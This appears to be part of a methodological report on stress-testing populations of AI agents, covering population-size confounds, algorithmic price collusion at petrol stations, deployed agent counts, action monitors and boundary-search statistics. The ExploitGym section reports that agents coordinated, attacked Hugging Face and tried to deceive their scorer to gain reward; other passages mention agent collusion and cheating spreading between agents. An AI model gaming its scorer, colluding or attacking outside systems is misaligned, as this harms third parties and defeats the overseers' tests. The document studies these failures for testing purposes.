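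| Outcome | Strongest factor | η² | Second factor | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents that change their answer between surveys | Number of agents | 0.230 | Base model | 0.200 |
| Change in consensus over the run | Base model | 0.090 | Seeing own answers | 0.028 |
| Classifier accuracy | Base model | 0.266 | Seeing own answers | 0.264 |
| Change in assortativity | Similar agents placed together | 0.088 | Number of agents | 0.037 |

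In the first row, agents in large populations appear to hold on to their opinions, which Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues think is very likely an artefact of the survey. Ten agents take a turn in each simulation step, nine by reading a thread and one by writing, and a survey follows every 250 steps. Every population therefore gets 2,500 turns between surveys, so agents in larger populations get fewer turns each on average.

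| Agents | Turns per agent between surveys | Share changing their answer, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 39 | 20% to 28% |
| 256 | 9.8 | 23% to 32% |
| 1,024 | 2.4 | 11% to 18% |
| 4,096 | 0.6 | 6% to 15% |

In the largest population, more than half of the agents have no turn between two surveys, and an agent that has read nothing new has little reason to change its answer. This alone can produce a large effect of population size. If agents changed their answers on 5% of turns at every population size, about 49% of them would give a different answer from one survey to the next in a population of 64, but only 3% would in a population of 4,096.

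The measured rates partly fit this explanation. They do not fall between 64 and 256 agents, where every agent has many turns, but they drop sharply at 1,024. However, from 1,024 to 4,096 agents, turns per agent fall by three quarters, while the rate for one model, Qwen, falls only from 16.0% to 14.9%. Surveying the 64 agents every four steps would take little compute and give them about as many turns between surveys as the 4,096 get. Any remaining difference in rates would be better evidence that population size has an effect.

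The same problem affects the whole run. After 2,500 steps, an agent in the smallest population has had about 390 turns and an agent in the largest about six, so comparing the final states confounds population size with turns per agent. Flint et al. avoided this in the naming game by counting one round as N interactions. Which quantity to hold fixed depends on the deployment. Agents that each work at a steady pace need equal turns per agent at every population size, but agents that queue for one shared server may get fewer turns each in practice as N grows.

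Surveying the agents can also change their behaviour. When they could see their own earlier answers, many of their posts turned to the survey's topic, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 94.3% to 98.4%. The effect of seeing earlier answers can also depend on population size. Among agents that changed their minds, it had no clear effect on the share that joined the majority in populations of 64 and 256, but raised that share by 7.5 percentage points in a population of 1,024 and by 6.4 points in one of 4,096. Tests using only the smaller populations would have missed this effect.

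The order of the answer options can also change the result. In a question about a vote between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, agents put 52% of their probability on Harris when her name came second and 85% when it came first. If a sweep's outcome is the majority opinion, reversing the options could substantially move the boundary between outcomes.

### Robustness checks in recent papers

In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) had a language model write influence campaigns aimed at 80 simulated agents, which use a formula to decide whether to cooperate. The proxy reward is the cooperation rate. The intended outcome is a score that multiplies cooperation by measures of the agents' autonomy, the integrity of their information and fairness between well-connected and other agents. With unrestricted campaigns, cooperation was 0.873 and the score 0.645. Under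 a full set of rules, cooperation was 0.770 and the score 0.741. A version with only simple filters came between them on both measures, so the proxy and the intended outcome rank the three policies in opposite orders.

De Curtò and de Zarzà then varied four parameters one at a time, testing five values of each with a single random seed and the full rules in place. The score stayed between 0.718 and 0.762, and they concluded that the advantage of their rules was robust. They concede that such a sweep cannot capture interactions between parameters and that populations of 500 or more might behave differently. They repeated the main comparison, but not the sweep, with five seeds.

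The sweep also did not vary a coefficient that the modellers chose and that largely determines the divergence between cooperation and the score. The simulation defines autonomy as 1 minus 0.18 times the agents' average exposure to influence, weighted by their susceptibility. Setting 0.18 to zero, with everything else as published, gives scores of 0.743 for the unrestricted campaigns and 0.752 under the full rules, so the gap shrinks from 0.096 to 0.009.

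In *Eco3S*, Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2026) simulated historical economies and the spread of news in a village. They tried populations of 100 to 10,000 agents and chose 2,000 for the historical scenarios and 200 for the village to balance stable results against cost. Along with these sizes, they chose the probability that an agent responds in a given step. It was 5% for 2,000 agents and 20% for 200, or about 100 and 40 responses per step, so population size and activity changed together. The study did not measure a proxy reward.

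Choosing a population size at which results are stable is sensible for reproducing a known historical pattern, but it is a poor way to find regime boundaries because it excludes the small populations in which outcomes depend on chance. Eco3S also has an automatic mode that revises the simulation until its trends look plausible or it reaches a limit of about ten rounds. If a tester expected the proxy to work, these revisions could remove a real divergence from the results.

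A comparison can also be unfair to one policy even when the simulation has no errors. Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026), in *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, simulated 30 residents of a care home with one language model, one prompt and four test seeds. Loneliness was both the target and the measured outcome. Average loneliness ended at 0.607 when the model assessed residents and fixed formulas adjusted the programme of visits, compared with 0.687 when the model set the programme directly and 0.674 when the programme never changed. But the formulas steadily increased visits to the maximum allowed, while the unchanging programme stayed at a lower level. Without a fixed programme at the maximum, the results don't show how much of the gain came from adapting and how much from more visits.

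### Precise answers about the wrong system

A sweep could pass all these checks and still be wrong about the real system. In a 2025 review quoted by Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, Larooij and Törnberg found that many social simulations with language models rely only on subjective judgements of whether the agents are believable. They concluded that even the most rigorous validation did not adequately show operational validity, which means that a model's output is accurate enough for its purpose. More runs would not fix this, because they only estimate the simulator's own boundary more precisely, and that boundary might be at 50 agents when the real system's is at 120.

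A simulation can also match the direction of a real effect but not its size. Wei and colleagues compared their simulated village with a field experiment in India. When only a few people had received the news, making it public who they were increased conversation by 774% in the simulation and 103% in the field. Matching the direction may be enough to support a claim about a mechanism, but the location of a regime boundary depends on the size of the effect.

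The reply is that this objection concerns simulations of people. An AI agent tested as itself does not stand in for anyone, so it cannot misrepresent human behaviour. The critics' own definitions are consistent with this reply, since both Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues and Ye and colleagues exclude systems built mainly to complete tasks. If a shop will use a certain model with a certain prompt to set its prices, researchers who test that model with that prompt are observing the real decision-maker.

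The reply holds only for the parts of the simulation that are real rather than modeled. In the pricing experiments, the sellers could be the same agents a shop would deploy, but a formula simulates the customers, and the boundary between competition and collusion may depend on how real customers respond. In the orchard simulations, the modeled regrowth rule determines when the resource collapses. De Curtò and de Zarzà use a real language model, but they simulate the 80 agents it influences with equations.

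It also fails when the tester replaces the agents with something cheaper to run. Johnson used very small models rather than the agents a company would deploy. Flint et al. replaced their agents with a table of probabilities, but checked the table against two of the four real models. Changing an agent's prompt also amounts to replacing the agent, as the 75-point fall in GPT-5.2's cooperation shows. A deployed agent will also meet people and other companies' agents, and the tester may know little about either.

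For AI agents, the main things to validate are the environment and the rest of the population. A tester can run the same agents in a small real deployment and in a simulation of the same size, then compare both the proxy reward and the intended outcome between the two. Disagreement would show that the simulator's boundary cannot yet be trusted, though agreement at one size does not guarantee agreement at another.

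### Nuisance factors to vary alongside the sweep

A nuisance factor is a detail that can change the result even though the tester is not studying it. The table lists the nuisance factors that should accompany a sweep of population size, composition and environment.

| Nuisance factor | Evidence that it matters | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording and layout | Cooperation of 98% or 23% in Ye and colleagues | Test at least three versions |
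| Presentation of past rounds | Up to 6.2 points for GPT-5.2 in the same study | Test a table and prose |
| Turns per agent and run length | Fewer changed answers in large populations in Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues | Hold turns per agent constant, then vary run length |
| Timing, wording and visibility of measurements | Harris at 52% or 85% in the same study | Reverse the options and hide the answers from agents |
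| Treatment of invalid replies | Recorded as defection by Ye and colleagues and as waiting by Ezaki and colleagues | Report their number and recalculate without them |
| Random seed | Profit gains of 4% and 43% in Lee's two batches | Repeat every configuration |

The tester should use the same model version and sampling settings as the deployment, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are. If the provider updates the model, the tester should repeat the runs near the boundary with the new version.

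Crossing every nuisance factor with every configuration would take too many runs. The tester can instead run the sweep with one version of the simulation and then concentrate the checks near the boundary. Three prompt layouts, two ways of presenting the history and two survey schedules give 12 versions. Running each version with 20 seeds on each side of the boundary takes 480 runs. The two configurations should be far enough apart that chance does not hide the difference between them, but close enough that the checks would detect a shift of practical importance.

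These checks can only overturn a boundary that the sweep has already found. If the sweep used the table layout for GPT-5.2, it might find cooperation everywhere, leaving no boundary to check. The tester should therefore also assign the 12 versions at random to configurations across the whole range, as Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues did with their settings, and look for any version that fails where the others succeed.

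## Agent numbers and mixes in deployed systems

A deployment has real customers and rivals, so there is no doubt about whether simulated ones behave realistically. But nobody configures a deployment to make comparisons. Firms decide for themselves whether to use an agent, and developers run as many agents as a job seems to need, so population size, composition and environment often change together.

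### Petrol stations with pricing software

The best field evidence on composition comes from Germany, where petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013. Pricing software that learns from sales and rivals' prices became widely available to stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compared local markets in which none, some or all of the stations had adopted it.

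As in the laboratory markets, the programs' proxy reward is profit, and the intended outcome is a competitive price. Assad and colleagues measured the margin, the gap between the retail and wholesale price. A wider margin is worse for drivers, but it raises the station's profit only if sales don't fall too much.

Stations do not usually announce that they use such software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from their prices. Two of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarise the procedure in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team tracked how many times a day each station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it responded to shocks in the crude oil price and in local weather. For each of these four markers, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they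 counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

| Local market | Effect of adoption on margins |
|---|---|
| One station | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | Almost 40% higher than where none adopt |

Across all adopters, margins rose by about 15%. Stations without a local rival did not gain, as they should have if the software had worked only by predicting demand better. The threshold in composition is unusually high, since two adopters out of three were not enough to raise margins. A regulator who studied only markets with a single adopter would have found the software harmless.

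Where all stations had adopted, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station therefore gained little by undercutting. Lee's language-model sellers rarely retaliated in this way, so similar high prices may have different causes in the two settings.

In a 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues reported that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing programs, and suggested that the programs needed this long to learn. A six-month trial would have missed the increase. The draft's data end in December 2018, so a market that adopted in mid-2017 contributes only about six months of higher margins.

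### Other explanations for the higher margins

Assad and colleagues' method of identifying adopters could create part of the pattern. Suppose one of two stations installs the software and the manager of the other follows its prices by hand. That manager now changes prices more often and responds faster, which is enough to meet two of the four markers. Some markets in the "all adopt" group might then contain one station using the software and one priced by hand. The oil and weather markers depend less on what a rival does, but a station could qualify without meeting them.

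Missing some real adopters would put some markets with full adoption in the "only some adopt" group, so that group would show part of the increase. If a quarter of its markets were misclassified this way, its average margins would be about 10% higher. The group showed no increase, which suggests that such mistakes were uncommon, provided the estimate is precise enough to detect a rise of that size.

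Adoption was not random either. A station with an ambitious new manager might both buy the software and raise its margins. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects adoption but should not affect margins in any other way. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, because headquarters may subsidise the software for reasons unrelated to any one station. The method fails if headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as the brand's pricing policy. In the 2021 draft, they tried local broadband quality as an alternative instrument, because the software needs a fast connection. The estimates were similar but somewhat larger, which a change in brand policy would not easily explain.

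It is also unclear what "all adopt" means, because the data do not show which program each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one vendor, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. If local rivals bought the same program, the vendor could have used data from all of them to coordinate their prices; otherwise, the programs must have arrived at high prices separately. Keppo and colleagues take the German result as a sign that collusion may require similar sellers, but the data cannot separate the effect of similarity from the effect of every station using software. Clark and Ershov call for a census of pricing software, partly to settle this.

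The estimates also moved between versions of the study. Assad and colleagues gave the first figures below in a 2020 working paper.

| Version | Markers of adoption | Stations counted as adopters | Average rise in margin | Rise where all adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not compared here | Not compared here | Not compared here | 28% (two stations) |
| 2021 | 3 | About 30% | About 9% | About 38% (two stations) |
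| Final | 4 | About 20% | About 15% | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

In all three versions, margins rose where every station had adopted, and partial adoption had no effect. The sizes of these increases are less certain, because the largest was probably estimated from a small and unusual group of markets. If 20% of stations adopted independently of their neighbours, only 4% of two-station markets and 0.8% of three-station markets would have full adoption.

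These programs also predate pricing by language models. Keppo and colleagues consider such deployments too recent to provide public data at scale, and argue that even if the data existed, they would rarely let anyone vary one difference between sellers at a time. Laboratory experiments can do this, and the earlier pricing studies used them to vary sellers' patience and access to information.

### Deployed and tested population sizes

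There is no field study of population size comparable to the one on petrol stations. Developers have published some counts of the agents they run, but these counts measure different things.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest group of agents known to have worked on one problem, with on the order of 10,000 running at once. The agents could run code and message others in their group. The problem asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, and OpenAI says its agents proved they can. This group found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model then took 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

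OpenAI wanted a correct proof. Its account includes no proxy reward and no comparison of groups of different sizes on the same problem. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem without viscosity in about 50 hours, but this does not show what 100 agents would have done on the harder one. During the work, OpenAI also moved agents over from other problems, passed useful ideas between groups and switched to a newer version of the model, so population size, composition and information all changed within a single run.

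A count of 10,000 agents also doesn't show how many others each agent dealt with. That many agents form about 50 million pairs. Agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages, so if each message had one recipient, at most about 5% of the pairs ever exchanged one. If agents posted to a shared channel, a single message could have reached thousands of them. These two cases describe very different populations, and many of the mathematical models assume that any two agents can interact.

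Crawley and Tanaka compare this deployment of 10,000 agents with OpenAI's published multi-agent results on cybersecurity tasks, which stop at 16 agents. The deployment is about 625 times as large. Going from one agent to 16 takes four doublings, and going from 16 to 10,000 takes more than nine. The comparison shows how far a developer would have to extrapolate from the published results to judge a group that large. As Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge, the tasks are different, so the comparison does not show that anyone has deployed 10,000 agents on cyberattacks. They propose raising population size in steps and measuring capability at each step, because their model predicts a critical size that small tests would miss.

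OpenAI's published cyber results cover at most sixteen agents, but researchers have tested larger groups on other tasks. Crawley and Tanaka cite an experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which up to 1,024 agents tried to reproduce software, and the pass rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents. They also cite a Microsoft study of risks in a network of more than a hundred agents.

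In those results, each agent in a large group produced less text than an agent working alone. Crawley and Tanaka fitted the agents' total text output and found that it grew as N^0.54 on the security benchmark and N^0.72 on the web-search benchmark. By these fits, 16 agents produce about 4.5 times as much text as one agent on the security benchmark and 7.4 times as much on the web-search benchmark, so each produces about 28% and 46% of what it would alone. A sweep that reports only N would hide this drop. OpenAI did not publish the number of trials, so the uncertainty of these fits is unknown.

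Anthropic has reported an even larger number of agents. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), about 30,000 were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. The reported figures do not include how many of them communicated, so they could be 30,000 separate populations of one, a single population of 30,000 or anything in between. Agents can also influence one another without messages, for instance by editing the same code, and Vaid's experiments showed that cheating can spread through a shared record.

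| Population | Number of agents | What the number counts | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published cyber tests | 1, 4 and 16 | Agents attempting one benchmark | Within the group |
| OpenAI's fluid problem without viscosity | Nearly 100 | Agents working together | Within the group |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 | Agents running at once in the successful group | Within the group, with ideas passed between groups |
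| Anthropic's internal platform | About 30,000 | Agents running at any one time | Not reported |

The count also depends on how an agent is defined. Crawley and Tanaka count a controller and its helpers as one unit if they act as one system. If each controller on Anthropic's platform had ten helpers, and the company had counted every helper as an agent, 30,000 agents would be about 2,700 units. Neither company explains in its published account how it treats helpers.

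Anthropic reported that an automated monitor, which checks each action before the agent carries it out, blocked one in about 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or at least 21,000. This figure measures how often the monitor intervened, which does not show how often agents were gaining reward at the expense of what their designers wanted. There is also no figure for a smaller population to compare it with. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026) adds that a second system reviews transcripts afterwards, and that the monitoring is meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. Anthropic evidently considers such behaviour possible, but the reported figures do not show how often it occurs.

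### Isolated agents that formed a group

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular software vulnerability. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but they formed a population. The proxy reward was a pass from an automated scorer, and the intended outcome was a genuine solution within the limits of the test. Some agents received impossible tasks by mistake, so they could pass only by cheating.

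*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two of whom work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They appear to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it, rather than to steal answers.

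Wijk and colleagues judge that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, would probably not have reached some of the group's results. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so an agent's individual score would have been a poor guide to its part in the group's cheating.

Influence was also very uneven. One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased internal model and roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. One cannot tell whether agents running the internal model were more likely to join or simply more numerous without knowing how many agents of each model could have joined.

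These numbers do not establish a tipping fraction. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined it, but the agents that made contact were not a random sample, because many had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat. The group's size, plans and available information also changed together over five days. Nobody ran the same test with 10 or 100 agents in contact, or with no impossible tasks, so we cannot tell from the incident which of these factors mattered. Wijk and colleagues also do not compare the scores of agents inside and outside the group. The agents clearly pursued the proxy reward against the intended outcome, but there is no measure of how far the two diverged.

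The count of 1,200 also covers only the period and events that the investigators examined. According to OpenAI, agents had used similar message boards during training since May, but the investigation did not cover that activity.

The incident shows that the effective population, meaning the agents that can influence one another, can exceed the number a test was designed for. Each run was designed to have N = 1, however many runs took place at once. But the effective population was larger than 1 for about 1,200 of the agents, so a tester who recorded the planned value would have attributed a group's behaviour to agents working alone.

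## How to choose the ranges to sweep

A sweep cannot detect a boundary outside its range, and the planned range may be too narrow. The ExploitGym agents, for example, formed a population far larger than their test was designed for. Testers can sweep the values they expect in deployment, the widest possible range, values around a boundary that theory predicts, or a range they extend until the results stop changing.

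### Four ways to set a range

The argument for sweeping around deployment values is that the tester has to support a claim about one particular system. A company that will run 40 agents gains little from learning what 5,000 would do, and a narrow range leaves money for more seeds in each configuration.

This works only if the company knows what it will deploy. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can choose how many agents to run and enforce a limit. Where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, the rules could cap numbers and types, but no organisation controls the others' agents. Open environments have no central authority, so nobody can promise that the population will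 stay within the tested range. Even full control does not guarantee this, as the ExploitGym case shows, where OpenAI governed all of the agents. The population can also leave the range when agents change type, as when people switch to AI in Baumann and colleagues' model.

Sweeping the widest range protects against bad forecasts, and a company can learn how much margin it has even from a failure well outside the expected values. But most of a very wide range may be uninteresting. In the harvesting model, most runs over the wider range ended in extinction. A wide sweep can also miss failures between the tested values if those values are too far apart.

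A theory can suggest sizes the tester would not otherwise have considered. Crawley and Tanaka's formula puts the critical size at 463 agents in an example where the laboratory tested at most 16. That prediction is very sensitive to the estimated collaboration gain, so the range has to cover the prediction's uncertainty as well as its central value.

The boundary in one factor may also depend on the value of another. In *The Role of Bifurcations in Parameter Estimation*, Beer, Kuehn and Piazzola (2026) studied a two-equation model of plants in dry regions, with no proxy reward, in which vegetation can persist only if rainfall exceeds twice the plants' death rate. They varied the death rate from 0.405 to 0.495, which moves the boundary in rainfall from 0.81 to 0.99. They therefore split the space into four regions, one of which contained the boundary, and computed Sobol indices separately in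 each. Above the boundary, plants survive only if enough are present at the start, so a sweep in that region also has to vary the starting state.

Testers can extend the range until results settle without needing a forecast or a theory. This suits cases like the naming game, where the number of agents at which the outcome became certain varied from two to about 10,000. The weakness of this method is that testers can mistake slow change for no change. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, success rises only from 10% with 16 agents to 12.2% with 32. A tester with 300 runs at each size could not tell these rates apart and might conclude that the results had settled, four doublings before the population starts to grow.

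None of the four methods is enough alone, but they can be combined. Deployment values define the claim the test has to support. Theory adds values on both sides of any predicted boundary, and a settling rule determines how far to raise N. The widest ranges are best explored with a search that takes little compute, which doesn't need many runs in uninteresting regions.

### Rankings that change with the ranges

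*Comparison of sensitivity analysis techniques*, by Confalonieri, Bellocchi and colleagues, applied several sensitivity methods to WARM, a simulation of rice growth, and found that the parameter rankings were largely stable across methods. Morris screening gave results comparable to those of methods that need much more computation.

Paleari and Confalonieri (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis*, kept to one method, Sobol decomposition, and varied the parameter distributions they gave it. Analysts usually take a parameter's range from published values, and two analysts who read different papers will choose different ranges. To imitate this, they generated many plausible distributions for each parameter from the literature and repeated the whole analysis for each set. The two most influential parameters swapped ranks in 22% of cases, even though the model being analysed,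 WARM, changes little in behaviour from one set of conditions to another. The results were most sensitive to the distributions of parameters that had non-linear effects or interacted with others, which are the kinds of effect that a regime boundary produces.

Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, after trying seven methods on three models of rivers and crops. The methods mostly agreed on which parameters mattered, but the team found the choice of ranges critical. Bounds that are too extreme can produce senseless outputs, and the rankings may differ considerably from those for narrower ranges. In one crop model, some parameter combinations produced an impossible amount of leaf, so the team tightened the bounds. All three models were deterministic, and neither these studies nor those of the rice model measured a proxy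 reward.

Testers of AI agents should be careful when copying this practice. An ecologist who sees an absurd output infers that the inputs were unrealistic and removes them. But if a tester removed every configuration in which the agents stripped the orchard, they would be deleting the findings. The safe rule is to exclude inputs that cannot occur, such as more customers' agents than the platform admits, and keep every output from the rest.

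Newman and colleagues considered repeating their analysis over many ranges but found too little literature to build the distributions they needed. There is even less for populations of language-model agents. A check that takes less work is to rank the factors over the full range, rank them again using only the runs within the expected deployment range, and report both rankings. This requires no extra runs if the tester drew the configurations at random. The tester can also extend a random design for regression if the range proves too narrow, whereas Newman and colleagues note that Morris and Sobol designs generally have to be restarted.

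### Ratios as well as counts

Suppose each of seven agents independently tries to use a resource with probability 2/7 each round, and the resource has room for two. By the binomial distribution, more than two agents try in 32% of rounds. The table shows what happens when the population doubles.

| Agents N | Capacity C | Chance that each agent attempts | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 2/7 | 32% |
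| 14 | 2 | 2/7 | 81% |
| 14 | 4 | 2/7 | 37% |
| 14 | 2 | 1/7 | 32% |

In a sweep over N with capacity fixed at two, doubling the population would add 49 percentage points of overload. The third row shows that doubling the agents and the capacity together adds about five points, so that much is due to size. The other 44 are due to scarcity, because holding capacity at two halves the capacity per agent. In the last row, agents respond to the crowding by attempting half as often, and the whole increase disappears.

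Sweeping N and C/N is therefore better than sweeping N and C. If N and C are both uniform over the same wide range, half of the configurations have room for every agent and cannot overload, while only a tenth have a C/N between 0.2 and 0.4, the range around the example. Using the ratio as a factor concentrates the runs where the outcome is uncertain. It also keeps the factors independent, as Sobol decomposition requires.

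The sweep still has to vary the raw count, because the ratio does not remove every effect of size. The five points in the example are one such effect. Chance also matters less in larger groups, and agents that read one another's opinions get longer prompts as the group grows.

### Spacing population sizes and mixing agent types

Doubling the population size at each step covers the range from 2 to 8,192 with 13 values, nine of them below 1,000. Eleven evenly spaced sizes between 2 and 10,000 would jump from 2 to about 1,000, leaving no sizes in between for systems whose behaviour changes in that range. Doubling also suits effects that depend on proportional growth, such as the collaboration gain.

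A doubling grid skips from two to four, so it would have missed the price peak that Keppo and colleagues found with three sellers. A tester should therefore try every whole number up to about six. The grid also contains only even numbers, which matters where agents vote or choose between two sides, because only an even group can tie. It is therefore worth also testing an odd number next to some of the even ones.

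Log spacing is also a choice of distribution, so it has the consequences that Paleari and Confalonieri found. In the two-threshold example, drawing N evenly on a log scale from 1 to 100 lowers the first-order index of the second type's share from 0.23 to 0.05, because few of the sampled populations are large enough to fail. Testers should use log spacing to find boundaries, and should report any ranking with the distribution that produced it.

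Composition has a different constraint, since the shares of all agent types must add up to one. One share describes a mix of two types, but with three, the result can also depend on which type is reduced to make room for another. In Lee's four-agent markets with two Gemini agents, final prices differed depending on whether the other two were Claude or DeepSeek agents. A grid in steps of 10% has 66 possible mixes of three types and 286 of four.

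Random sampling takes less computation but is easy to get wrong. Drawing three uniform numbers and dividing each by their sum favours even mixes, so one type exceeds 80% of the population in only 3% of draws. Replacing each number with its negative logarithm before summing and dividing makes all mixes equally likely and raises that figure to 12%. Populations dominated by one type matter because the tipping fractions calculated for opinions ranged from 2% to 22%. A population of 10 cannot contain a 2% minority, so at the low end the tester should use counts instead of shares and include runs with zero, one, two and four agents of the rarer type.

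### Searching for failures and boundaries

A grid sweep spreads its runs evenly, whether or not a configuration is informative. Calvez and Hutzler point out that some collective behaviour appears only under very specific conditions, and they propose treating the exploration of an agent-based model as an optimisation problem. Miller (1998), in *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*, applied the same idea to testing. He used an automatic search, rather than sampling, to look for parameter combinations that would break a model, and demonstrated it on World3, a simulation of the world's population and resources. BehaviorSearch, a tool for models written in the NetLogo environment, lets the user write a score for any behaviour of interest and uses evolutionary search to maximise it. A user looking for divergence could use regret as the score.

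Maximising regret finds the worst configuration but does not outline the region around it. Scenario discovery outlines that region using runs the tester already has. Its usual algorithm, the patient rule induction method (PRIM), starts with a box that contains every configuration. It repeatedly removes a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the runs, choosing the side whose removal most raises the proportion of failures among the remaining runs. The result is a short rule, such as "more than 50 agents and a share above 0.3". The tester then checks what proportion of runs inside the box fail and what proportion of all failures the box contains. If the factors are N and C, a boundary in C/N is a diagonal line, which a box fits badly, and this is another reason to use the ratio.

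Pattern space exploration searches for varied outputs instead. The algorithm divides the possible outputs into cells and records which ones the simulation has produced. It then slightly changes configurations that led to rarely visited cells to try to reach new ones. If the outputs are proxy reward and intended outcome, cells with a high proxy and a low outcome represent failures. The search can find these failures without anyone having guessed which configurations cause them.

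To trace a boundary precisely, level-set estimation fits a statistical model that predicts the regret μ(x) at each untested configuration x, with a standard error s(x). If L is the highest regret the tester will accept, a common rule is to run next the configuration with the largest value of

1.96 s(x) − |μ(x) − L|

The value is high where the prediction is uncertain and close to the limit. With L = 0.2, a configuration predicted at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.1 scores 0.15. A configuration predicted at 0.6 with a standard error of 0.15 scores −0.11, since it almost certainly fails and another run would add little information.

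An algorithm designed for agent populations comes from Brueckner and Parunak, in *Resource-Aware Exploration of the Emergent Dynamics of Simulated Systems*, published in 2003. Their agents each choose a colour and try to differ from their neighbours, but learn of the neighbours' changes only after a delay. In one regime the agents solve most conflicts. In another they act on old messages and keep undoing one another's corrections. Near the boundary, some seeds end in one regime and some in the other, and the algorithm looks for this overlap:

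1. Place several searchers on a grid of configurations.
2. Run the simulation at each searcher's configuration with a few different seeds.
3. Rescale the results so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, sort them, and list the gaps between neighbouring values. The configuration's score is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean.
4. Choose at random between running another seed and moving on, with another seed more likely where the score is high. A searcher that has used the maximum number of seeds has to move.
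5. Move to a neighbouring configuration, favouring known high scores and the direction of searchers with better scores.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

For example, regrets of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.80 and 0.82 form two clusters separated by a large gap and score about 1.5, while regrets of 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.16 score about 0.3. Because of the rescaling, a set of nearly identical regrets with one slightly unusual value also scores high, so a tester should ignore gaps too small to matter in practice.

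Brueckner and Parunak searched over the number of agents and the number of neighbours each one has. They found the boundary between regimes in 20,046 runs, compared with 121,810 for a full sweep, and confirmed it with smaller sweeps. As a proxy, each agent was rewarded for having a different colour from its neighbours, and the intended outcome was few colour clashes overall. The search scored how undecided the agents were instead of either of these, so it mapped regimes without testing whether the proxy and the outcome diverged. At a minute per run, 20,046 runs would take about two weeks. With language-model agents, it makes sense to search with a faster substitute first and then repeat the suspicious configurations with the real agents.

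### What a clean result shows

If a configuration fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with the clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Twenty clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence, and it takes 300 to lower that bound to 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, and it applies only to the configuration tested. A tester who wants 95% confidence in the bounds for 50 configurations at once has to replace the 3 with 6.9, so 300 clean runs in each give a bound of 2.3%. The runs also have to be independent, which they are not if agents carry notes from one run to the next.

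If the tester instead draws a new configuration at random for every run, 300 runs without a failure bound the average failure rate over the whole range at 1%. The average can be this low even if every run fails in a small region of the range.

A search that finds no failure supports neither statement, because the algorithm selects its test points instead of sampling at random. A failure it finds is real if it recurs with new seeds. To make a negative result informative, the tester can measure how well the search finds known failures. She alters the simulator so that it fails in a small, randomly chosen region, runs the search, and repeats this with other regions. If the search finds all 60 planted regions, it misses fewer than about 5% of regions of that size and kind. The tester must still judge whether a real failure would resemble the planted ones.

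The 3/n rule also assumes that the tester fixes n in advance and sees no failures. In practice, developers fix or plan for each failure as it appears, and testing continues until they feel ready to stop. They then want to know how likely the next run is to show a new kind of failure. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If six kinds of failure have each appeared once in 400 runs, the estimate is 1.5%.

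*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this quantity into a stopping rule. The developer chooses a tolerance ε and an error rate α, checks an upper bound on the chance of an unseen failure after every run, and stops once the bound falls below ε. With probability at least 1 − α, the true chance is then below ε, however often the developer checked.

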